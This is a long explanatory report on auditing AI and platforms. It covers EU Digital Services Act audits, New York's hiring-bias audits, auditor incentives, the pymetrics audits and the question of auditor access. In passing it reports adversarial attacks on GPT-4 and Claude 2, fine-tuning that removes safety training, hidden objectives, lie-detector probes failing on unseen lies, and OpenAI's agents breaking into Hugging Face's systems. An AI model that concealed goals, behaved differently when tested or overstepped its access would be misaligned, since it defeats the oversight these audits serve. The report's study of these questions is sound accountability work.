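By December 2026 the Commission had fined three companies a total of €870 million, according to *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026). AliExpress and Temu accounted for 86% of this, and X for the remaining €120 million. Yet auditors gave 19 services a negative overall opinion in 2025 alone. One minor breach is enough for a negative opinion, so a fine for each shouldn't be expected. But with so few fines, a platform can fail its audit every year without being punished.

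It isn't clear how much the audits help the Commission choose its cases. KPMG traces 15 investigations to the Commission's own requests for information, and the delegated regulation describes audits as only one of several sources for regulators. The Commission could use the audits more by following up whenever a platform refuses to implement a recommendation, or by investigating platforms whose auditors do inadequate work, as Holznagel suggests.

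The duty to respond is an improvement on New York's law, but how much it achieves depends on what the auditor recommends. In its reply to BDO's comments on out-of-court disputes, X (2025) wrote that the recommendation was "not applicable" because BDO hadn't asked for any measures. When an auditor does ask for something specific, regulators and campaigners can use the published reply to check whether the company did what it promised, or to challenge its reasons for not acting.

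The one advantage of New York's law is that its audits, despite their faults, report a number that bears directly on how software treats applicants. A European auditor can pass a platform's child-protection measures without publishing how often children see harmful content, and Scott and Jahangir note that the reports don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. The EU has a better system for getting audits published and answered, but its audits have been weakest on the harms that matter most.

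The Commission began consulting on a review of the Act on 4 December 2026. The audits will soon cover an AI chatbot, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* gives the end of December as the deadline for meeting the extra duties, so ChatGPT's first audit report is due by about the end of 2027. The public may not see it until March 2028.

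## Why might an auditor go easy on the company it audits?

EU law bans fees that depend on an audit's result, but a platform still chooses its auditor and can switch later. X switched after FTI's critical first audit, although the criticism may not have been the reason. Employers in New York can also choose and replace their auditors. An auditor who wants to keep a client therefore has a reason to please it. Most audits leave room for leniency, because somebody has to decide which data to test and how bad a result must be to count as a failure.

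The company also helps set the scope, so it can steer the auditor away from weak points before work begins. The auditor's firm may hope to sell the company other services worth more than the audit. The people a bad system harms are not the auditor's clients. A woman refused a loan by the invented bank can't dismiss its auditor, and she probably doesn't know an audit took place. She sees only her own refusal, so she can't tell that the auditor missed a pattern.

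A company can pressure even an assessor it doesn't pay, by threatening to withdraw access. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said in a LessWrong thread about outside assessments that losing official relationships with AI developers "would be a bummer" for Redwood but wouldn't threaten its existence. An organisation that only tests unreleased models would have much more to lose.

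He also described a problem with missing information. If an assessor makes its best guess about what a company withholds, a company with something to hide does better by keeping quiet. But if the assessor assumes the worst, the company can reply that the assessor has no idea what is going on. When the website AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security for disclosing little, some Google DeepMind staff said this made the ratings less credible.

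### When leniency pays

A simple model compares what an auditor risks by being strict with what it risks by being lenient. Leniency pays when:

chance of losing the client × value of its business > chance that a missed fault is exposed × penalty

Suppose the bank's business is worth $300,000 to its auditor over the next few years, and that reporting the gap between men's and women's approval rates would create a 50% chance of losing it. Reporting the gap then has an expected cost of 0.5 × $300,000 = $150,000. If the auditor ignores the gap, there is a 2% chance that somebody exposes the failure, which would cost the auditor $2 million in damages and lost work. Ignoring the gap has an expected cost of 0.02 × $2 million = $40,000, so the auditor is better off financially ignoring it. If the chance of exposure were 10%, the expected cost of ignoring the gap would rise to $200,000, and the auditor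 would do better to report it. The two costs are equal when the chance of exposure is 7.5%.

Selling other services makes the problem worse. If the auditor also expects $1 million from advising the bank, strictness costs 0.5 × $1.3 million = $650,000, and the chance of exposure would have to exceed 32.5% to outweigh that cost.

Heavier penalties help only up to a point, because a small audit firm can't pay more than it has. If the auditor would go bankrupt after losing $1 million, a $10 million penalty deters it no more than a $1 million one. But if the bank can't replace its auditor, the auditor loses nothing by being strict, even when it is unlikely to be caught going easy.

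The model leaves out honesty, which matters to many auditors, including the one in New York who said the firm would never pick flattering data. It also leaves out the cost of auditing. A thorough audit takes longer than a superficial one, so an auditor competing on price has a reason to do less work even if the client would accept bad news.

### Shopping for an opinion

A company can get a lenient audit even if every auditor is honest, by hiring several in confidence and publishing only the best result. Suppose the bank's software is a borderline case, and each of three auditors has a 30% chance of passing it because they would use different samples and measures. If the bank hires all three, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

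Accountants call choosing an auditor for the answer it is likely to give "opinion shopping". The bank can do this without paying for three audits, by asking each firm about its methods before signing a contract. The EU's rules make it hard to hide a finished audit, because the Commission receives every report, but they don't stop a platform from interviewing several auditors and hiring the most lenient one.

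### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from pollution control in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. The auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and water emissions, and sent the results to the regulator.

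The rules already included safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, an audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for a false report. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave most of them only a formal review.

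The researchers took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to need an audit and randomly put about half of them under a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
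- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise checks at plants under the old system and found that ordinary audits had greatly understated pollution. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had placed 73% of the plants just under the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, while the engineers found only 19% in that range.

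| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit under the new system. The improvement therefore can't be due only to better auditors choosing to join the scheme.

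About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically spread around their average. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group strongly affected the average. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

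The plants that cut their pollution were the dirtiest ones, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Honest audits probably affected those plants most because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases.

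The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because every plant under that system received all the parts. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat checks, auditors could take a higher fee without doing better work, and repeat checks would achieve less if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. They also warn that the effects might fade if auditors eventually began to collude with the people checking them.

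### What carries over to AI

The problem in Gujarat seems similar to the one in AI auditing, but the solution is harder to apply to AI. Gujarat's limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre of air, and a second laboratory could repeat the measurement at the same chimney ten days later. If the two readings were far apart, somebody had probably made a mistake or lied.

Some AI audits are almost as easy to check. A second auditor could recalculate the bank's approval gap or a New York impact ratio from the same records, probably for less than the cost of sampling a chimney. But honest auditors could disagree about whether a platform has taken effective measures against systemic risks. In those cases, a bonus for agreeing with the checker would reward auditors for guessing the checker's opinion. The checker could still find out whether the auditor had done the tests it described,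 which would be useful given how little testing some of the European reports mention.

Random assignment also needs enough competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the experiment's first year, all doing much the same job. An auditor of an advanced AI system may need months to understand it, so changing auditors every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors need time to learn about a client, as in financial audits of complicated companies. But long assignments also bring auditors closer to their clients, and Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Paying auditors from a central pool, as some proposals for AI audits recommend, would remove the financial motive to go easy on a client but not the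 bias that comes from closeness.

Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because the regulator punished the worst polluters. New York could get more accurate impact ratios by assigning auditors by lottery, but Local Law 144 still wouldn't require an employer with a bad ratio to improve it.

### The pymetrics audit

Northeastern University's audit of pymetrics, published in 2021, shows that researchers can work carefully even when the company they audit is paying them. Pymetrics ranked job applicants by how they played a set of online games. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues explain that they accepted payment because they didn't want to set a precedent that only people who could afford to work for free could be credible auditors.

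Under the contract, Northeastern University's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement*, pymetrics paid the university $104,465 in three instalments. As Engler noted, the money came before the findings, so pymetrics couldn't withhold a payment if it disliked them. Pymetrics could review a publication for 30 days before its release to protect its secrets, and could require the text to mention any repairs it made, but it couldn't edit the findings. The researchers put the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report online, and the university's *Algorithm Audits* page still explains them.

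Other terms favoured the company. It could use the university's name and logo in a press release announcing the project, before anybody knew the result. The lead auditor also had to promise not to work for pymetrics' competitors, which protected the company's secrets but did not make him more independent.

The auditors tried to get a biased model past pymetrics' fairness test by feeding its code manipulated training data, as a client might, but they failed. They also found that nothing in the code stopped pymetrics' own data scientists from releasing a model without running the test. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors considered this a reasonable safeguard and concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

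Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, which was one of the complaints in the open letter against the paper. According to the university page, though, only the auditors wrote the original report. The researchers also faced a less obvious pressure, because they hoped their audit would encourage other companies to volunteer, and a damning result could have discouraged them. Nothing suggests that this changed their findings, but a contract can't remove that kind of incentive.

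*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence about pymetrics' software. It uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, above the four-fifths (0.80) threshold.

When the researchers examined positions separately, 10.6% of those with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, meaning a ratio below 0.8 and a gap too large to be chance. These positions received 26% of Black candidates' applications. If the software had recommended Black candidates for them as often as the most favoured group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. About 60% of applicants hadn't stated their race, so the true number could well be higher. Pymetrics'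 owner, Harver, did not respond when Fortune (2026) asked for comment.

This doesn't prove that the Northeastern auditors got anything wrong. They examined the test that pymetrics ran on a reference group of past players before releasing a model, and real applicants for a particular job may differ from that group. Pymetrics said it tested models again on real applicants and replaced any model that failed. That second test should have caught these disparities, but the auditors had left it out of their scope.

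A later audit missed them for a different reason. In June 2023, BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* gave pymetrics a "PASS" under New York's law, with a ratio of 0.915 for Black applicants. Pymetrics had run the tests itself on pooled data from many employers, which can hide a low ratio at any one of them. BABL AI interviewed staff, read documents, inspected samples of the data and watched some of the analysis. It said that its fee had no bearing on its decision and that it was not certifying the software as free of bias. Under its criteria, pymetrics had to justify any ratio below 0.8, so the pooled ratio of 0.915 needed no justification.

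Neither auditor had to hide or soften a result, because the questions they had agreed to answer didn't cover the fault. An auditor who insisted on testing every position might not have been hired. If clients influence audits mainly by shaping their scope, rules about fees will achieve less than the model implies.

### Do reputation and liability keep auditors honest?

An audit is worth paying for only if other people believe it, so an auditor caught being lenient could lose all its clients. Suppose the bank's auditor has 100 clients, each worth $300,000. Getting caught would put $30 million at risk, so leniency towards the bank would lose money on average once the chance of getting caught passed 0.5%. By this reasoning, large, well-known firms should be the strictest. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets can give auditors better incentives, and they found some evidence that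 a reputation for accuracy earned higher fees even in Gujarat.

The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after the fraud at its client Enron, shows that the penalty for lax auditing can be severe but doesn't always deter it. Andersen was one of the largest accounting firms in the world and had a strong reason to protect its name. A common explanation, given in a reply to Buck's comments, is that Enron was too big a client to lose. Individual incentives may matter too, since the partner in charge of a large account can lose much of their income if the client leaves, while the whole firm shares the damage to its reputation.

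Studies suggest that credit-rating agencies also go easy on the companies that pay them. Duflo and colleagues cite two examples. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied a single agency and found that its surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with business. Both studies concern ratings rather than audits, but the agencies were well known and their mistakes could become very public.

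American law regulates financial auditors instead of relying on the market to discipline them. Since 2002, a separate oversight body has decided who may audit public companies, investigated auditors and imposed fines. The law also limits the other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. Companies still hire their own auditors. New York's hiring law created no comparable body to supervise bias auditors.

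Professional liability is also a weaker threat in AI. Northeastern's contract capped what pymetrics could claim from the university at $104,465, the amount pymetrics had paid. A cap like this is reasonable for a research project. But if it were the only penalty in the model, an auditor would be better off being lenient even if it were certain to be exposed, because $104,465 is less than the $150,000 that being strict costs. The cap doesn't cover claims by job applicants, but they would have to discover the fault and then show that the auditor owed them something.

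An auditor also has a reason to stay on good terms with a regulator that can take away its licence. Gujarat's auditors were in this position, but many still invented readings because the regulator seldom checked. A reputation for leniency can even bring in business if clients know which auditors are lenient and the public doesn't.

### The allegations against Delve

Something like this may have happened in computer security. Many companies buy a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses their security controls, because customers ask for one before trusting them with data. A start-up called Delve sold software that automated much of the paperwork, and advertised itself as the fastest service available. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused it of fabricating evidence for the reports, writing the auditors' conclusions for them and sending clients to audit firms that rubber-stamped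 the result (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026).

According to *The Delve Reckoning*, on the security blog Cyber Matters, 493 of 494 leaked reports were essentially the same document, down to the grammatical errors, with a different company's name in each. Delve denies the allegations. It says that it supplied only standard templates and doesn't issue reports, and that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions (IANS Research, *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance*, 2026).

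Templates could explain much of the similarity, since many small software companies use the same cloud services and similar controls. They would not explain conclusions written before a client had described its business, as is also alleged. Cyber Matters also treats it as close to miraculous that none of the 259 reports covering a period of time recorded a security incident. How surprising this is depends on how common reportable incidents are. If each company had a 2% chance of one, the chance of none among 259 would be about 0.5%, which would be very suspicious. If each had a 0.5% chance, the chance of none would be about 27%.

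Reputation did have some effect. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* names three clients that announced they were moving to Delve's rivals. But they did so only after an anonymous accusation and a leak of hundreds of reports. Before then, Delve's clients had little reason to complain about an easy audit, because they were buying a document to show to somebody else. IANS Research warns that the companies that relied on flawed certificates may bear the legal risk. In June, Kelly (2026) was still warning company boards in *Rubber-Stamp Audits* about the spread of "SOC audit mills" selling cheap and easy assurance.

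## What must an auditor be able to see?

An auditor with no reason to be lenient can still miss a fault if the company doesn't show it the right evidence. Auditors need different kinds of access to answer different questions, though companies and auditors often argue about access as if it were a single quantity. A company can freely grant one kind and withhold another, as ShotSpotter did when it offered its code but not its data.

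### What each kind of access can settle

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the invented bank's loan software and cut-off score treat women fairly.

| What the auditor sees | A question it can settle | A question it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | What has the bank promised about fair lending? | Does it keep the promise? |
| Black-box queries | Does changing only the applicant's sex change the decision? | How many real women does the bank refuse? |
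| Outputs with scores | How close did a refused applicant come to the cut-off? | Why was the score low? |
| Model internals | Which inputs lowered the score? | Do loan officers overrule the score? |
| Training data and records | Did the bank train the model mostly on loans to men? | How does the finished model treat women? |
| Logs of actual use | What is the approval gap among real applicants? | Would the people it refused have repaid? |
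| Interviews with staff | Who chose the cut-off, and what reason do they give? | How large is the gap? |

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. The auditor could submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex. If the decision stays the same, the software may still penalise something more common among women, such as years of part-time work. The auditor would find the nine-point gap in the bank's own records, provided nobody had pooled them with other lenders'. If the records include scores, the auditor can also work out whether a different cut-off would narrow the gap.

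Model internals are the numerical weights a model learned in training and the intermediate calculations it makes for each input. An auditor can use these to see which inputs lowered a score in a simple scoring model, but researchers can interpret only parts of the calculation in a large language model, which has billions of weights.

### Are queries enough?

As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside auditors could do little more than query the most advanced AI models. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) feared that this would become the norm. Google had told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Some assessors have since seen more, including evaluators who work inside AI companies, but the paper's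 argument is still the standard case for deeper access.

Its main point is that queries can reveal faults but can't prove that a model has none. A model accepts far more inputs than anybody can try, so auditors have to guess which ones might cause trouble. A developer that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Queries also test the whole product at once. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the auditor can't tell whether the model itself refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. The difference would matter if somebody stole the model and ran it without the filter.

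An auditor with access to a model's internals can search for failures more efficiently, by calculating which small changes to an input push the model towards a bad output. Researchers used this method to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. They developed the attacks on openly available models, whose internals they could see, then found that they also worked on the closed ones. Auditors can also give a model a little extra training to see whether a dangerous ability returns. Researchers have shown that training on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo a language model's safety training.

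Internals can even provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. If no detector can identify the user's politics from the model's internal calculations, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to them. The strength of this evidence depends on the quality of the detectors, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

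"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" also argues that auditors should see "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets, for instance, found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that an auditor needs at least black-box access to the finished model. The same training data, training procedure or design can produce many different models, so none of these shows how a particular model behaves. They compare querying a model to crash-testing a car, which shows how the car performs without requiring an inspection of every component. An auditor can also reuse the queries after the developer redesigns the model.

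They accept that auditors can't learn from queries what developers intended or whether they worked carefully, which can matter in court. Around 2017, for example, one formula in Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". Facebook's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked Facebook to justify it years earlier, though the formula alone wouldn't have revealed its effects.

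The two papers are compatible, since a minimum need not be sufficient. But Cen and Alur overstate the reliability of black-box audits when they say the results are guaranteed to match a system's behaviour in practice, because a system may behave differently when tested than in use.

### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur also show that the value of evidence depends on what the auditor assumes before seeing it. Suppose the limit for the bank is a gap of three percentage points, and the bank gives the auditor its decisions on 100 men and 100 women. It approved 70 of the men and 61 of the women, a gap of nine points. With so few people, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the true gap could be anything from four points in women's favour to 22 in men's.

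The bank passes if the auditor presumes compliance until the evidence shows otherwise, but fails if it has to prove that it complies. If the sample grew to 8,000 men and 8,000 women and the approval rates stayed the same, the margin of error would shrink to about 1.5 points and the bank would fail either way. Presuming compliance therefore gives a bank with something to hide a reason to hand over as little data as possible.

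New York City's hiring law calls for enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but doesn't specify what the auditor should presume. Cen and Alur point out that a statistical test can reject a presumption but can't confirm it. If the auditor presumes that a tool is fair, and it is, no amount of data will produce a statistically significant result showing that it is fair.

### How much does deeper access help?

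Neither paper measured how much each kind of access improves an audit. Cen returned to the question with two colleagues in November 2026. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far into a model the auditor could see, how many queries or responses it had, and how large its own network was, which stood in for computing power. They ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

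The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers built 1,650 small models with known gaps. Increasing the number of queries from four to 100 reduced the average error by four to ten percentage points, as long as the auditor's network was reasonably large. Seeing the internals reduced it by only one to three points, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs. These results suggest that the bank's auditor should ask for more decisions before asking for the model's weights.

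In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the auditor had to detect this. Goyal and colleagues scored auditors on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5 however many queries they made. Seeing the model's raw score raised the auditors' average score by 0.08, seeing the internal layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and seeing the layer nearest the input raised it by another 0.05. With all of this access, the average was still only about 0.7, although auditors who could make many queries did better.

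The third task was to detect lies told by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Auditors with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the models' internals scored 0.90 on average. Those with only 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer scored 0.92, and those with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. Access to more layers barely improved the score.

The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't seen in training. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie they did no better than chance. Training on more transcripts often made this worse, perhaps because the detectors had learned the signs of one kind of lie too closely. An auditor who reported only the 0.99 would badly mislead readers.

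Goyal and colleagues conclude that a company and an auditor could sometimes agree on more queries instead of access to internals. That would work for detecting fairness gaps but not manipulated answers, where queries without internals were useless. The first two tasks used tiny models and artificial data, and a better-designed auditor might achieve more with the same access. The experiments also left out documents, logs and interviews, which may matter more than any of the three resources tested for establishing what a company knew.

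Casper and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which researchers hid an objective in a language model. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, while a team that could only send queries did not. This supports their argument that auditors need more than query access, at least for deliberately concealed faults.

### Legal rights to information

The auditors that large platforms hire under the EU's Digital Services Act already have a right to all relevant data. Article 40 of the Act gives a more limited right to researchers whom the platform hasn't hired. They apply directly to the platform for data that is already public, such as posts. For data that isn't public, a national regulator must approve them as "vetted researchers". The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, lists personalised recommendation histories and internal documents as examples of such data.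 Before the Act, access depended on what platforms chose to offer, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator. Coimisiún na Meán decides most applications for vetted status because most of the platforms have their European base in Ireland.

The conditions are demanding. Applicants must belong to a research institution, study a systemic risk in the EU, have no commercial interest, meet strict security standards and show that they can't get the data elsewhere. They must also apply separately for each platform. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026) contains notes on a talk in which Katrin Weller, of the research institute GESIS, said that researchers have to imagine what data a platform holds before they can request it, and that the catalogues platforms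 must provide are still superficial.

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application website opened. Their team wanted to study whether paid influencers and live streams had unfairly promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Ireland's regulator refused in February 2026, finding fault on five of seven counts. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) blame themselves for much of this. They had failed to prove even that they were university researchers, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and hadn't realised that the decision would be made entirely under Irish law.

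They weren't the only ones without data. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, quoted a Commission official as saying that nobody had yet obtained access but that the process was improving. In mid-September, almost eleven months after applications opened, Weller said that regulators still hadn't approved any. Even after approval, a platform can ask for changes, go to mediation or appeal, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson.

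So far, the vetted route under Article 40 has not helped anyone who needed evidence within a year. It is too early to call the article a failure, since a new procedure for very sensitive data was bound to start slowly. The right to public data has had more effect. The Commission has enforced it through several investigations, commitments from AliExpress and its fine against X.

Regulators have stronger powers than researchers. The Commission can demand information from the largest platforms, which must also explain their algorithms to regulators, as Peers sets out. If a platform ignores a finding that it broke the law, the Commission can add daily penalties to the fine. But a regulator has to know what to ask for, and laws often don't require companies to volunteer the information. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, California's law on advanced AI didn't require OpenAI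 to report it. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk.

### Safe harbours for uninvited testers

Anyone can query a public chatbot, but researchers who test one for dangerous behaviour usually break its terms of service. The company can then close their accounts or sue them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. For example, Midjourney repeatedly suspended, without warning, the account of an artist who showed that its image generator reproduced existing work.

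They proposed that AI companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company wouldn't sue people who test its systems in good faith. In the United States, it could otherwise sue them mainly under a law against unauthorised access to computers and a copyright law against bypassing technical protections. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and would offer a transparent appeal if it did. Researchers would have to protect users' privacy, report faults promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

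The company can't be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic protected some security testers but reserved "final and sole discretion" over who qualified. Such a policy gives little assurance to a researcher who embarrasses the company.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its protection to research on "model issues" and, in limited cases, to academic safety research (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, 2025). After the proposal came out, Anthropic began paying people who found new ways around its safeguards against the most dangerous uses. Cohere's policy allowed deliberate stress tests, but without an explicit legal promise. No major developer offered comprehensive protection.

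Lawmakers had done less. The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy predates the letter and doesn't clearly cover tests for bias or harmful answers. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council called for laws that explicitly protect such tests. In February 2025 Klyman and colleagues were still urging legislators to require safe harbours if companies wouldn't adopt them voluntarily.

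A safe harbour requires little from companies, and it would protect the uninvited research they are least likely to commission. But a company's promise not to sue can't prevent a criminal prosecution, for instance if a tester makes an image generator produce illegal pictures. Companies would also need a way to tell researchers from criminals who claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies vouch for the researchers. A safe harbour also gives nobody deeper access than an ordinary customer has, so it wouldn't let an outsider see the bank's lending records.

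### Trade secrets, security and personal data

Companies object that auditors could leak trade secrets, and some laws give this objection great weight. Cen and Alur note that California's privacy law requires risk assessments but does not oblige businesses to reveal trade secrets in them. Casper and colleagues reply that financial auditors routinely handle secrets under confidentiality agreements, with penalties for misuse. AI companies also trust employees with the same secrets, although competitors regularly try to recruit them. This is a good reply to a blanket refusal, but a confidentiality agreement written to protect the model may also hide the findings, as OpenAI's right to redact the Hugging Face report could have done.

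A leaked model would also be a security problem, because criminals could use it without safeguards. One way to prevent leaks is to let auditors examine the model only in a secure room on the company's premises. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. Secure rooms allow thorough work, but they are expensive and favour large audit firms over small research groups. The company also controls the building, so it can limit how long auditors stay unless the law or a contract prevents this.

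Staged access avoids the travel. The auditor develops tests on a mock version of the model and data, then submits them to be run on the real versions and receives only the results. The weights never leave the company's servers. But some combinations of results could let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so the company needs a way to object to particular tests, and someone independent has to settle the dispute. An auditor who finds something unexpected also has to submit another test instead of examining the model or data directly. Ordinary customers pose some of the same risks. Goyal and colleagues cite studies in which people with normal access extracted training data or copied a model's abilities.

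With staged access, the auditor has to trust that the company ran the tests on the real model. Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need for that trust. The bank would publish a digital fingerprint of its model, calculate the approval gap on an agreed set of records, and produce a proof that the calculation was correct and used the model with that fingerprint. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the model or the records. The proof wouldn't show that the records were complete. It also wouldn't show that the bank used the same model for its customers, unless the bank supplied proofs for those decisions too. Proofs for large models take a lot of computing power, and they can be used only for questions that somebody has turned into a calculation.

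Personal data raises a different problem, because the people in the records haven't agreed to an audit. When vetting began under Article 40, the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, called for safeguards for users' privacy as well as for businesses' legitimate interests. Weller observed that platforms call their data too sensitive for researchers while selling it to paying customers. Still, a leaked list of refused borrowers, or of teenagers who watched videos about self-harm, could seriously harm the people on it.

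The usual privacy safeguards are removing names, keeping the records on a secure system and publishing only totals. Removing names doesn't always prevent identification, especially in small groups, and a bias audit may need details that help identify people, such as ethnicity or disability. Secrecy also makes the auditor's work harder to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that researchers who obtain data under Article 40 won't be able to share it outside their team, so other scientists can't repeat the analysis to find mistakes.

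## What would continuous monitoring catch that a yearly audit misses?

Even an auditor with access to all of the bank's records can examine only what has happened so far. The audit's finding applies to one version of the software, one year's applicants and one cut-off score, any of which may change the day after the auditor leaves. Continuous monitoring means measuring a system's results regularly while people use it, and investigating when those results cross set limits.

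### Why a yearly result goes stale

Developers can update their software between audits. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of safety in medical AI, cites a 2026 finding that 44.9% of the radiology AI devices on the US market had received software updates. The data can change too. According to *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology*, an algorithm may perform worse when a hospital switches to a stronger MRI scanner. Users can also change thresholds. If the bank raises its cut-off from 600 to 650, and many women score between the two because of years in part-time work, the approval gap will widen even though the software is the same.

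Suppose the bank passes its audit in January with a gap of two percentage points, just inside its limit of three. On 1 March it installs an update that widens the gap to nine. About 8,000 women apply each year, so the update leads the bank to refuse roughly 47 more of them every month. By the next January it would have refused about 470 more women, compared with 140 if it had checked after three months. A yearly audit might also barely show a recent change. If the bank had installed the update on 1 November, the average gap for the calendar year would be only 3.2 points.

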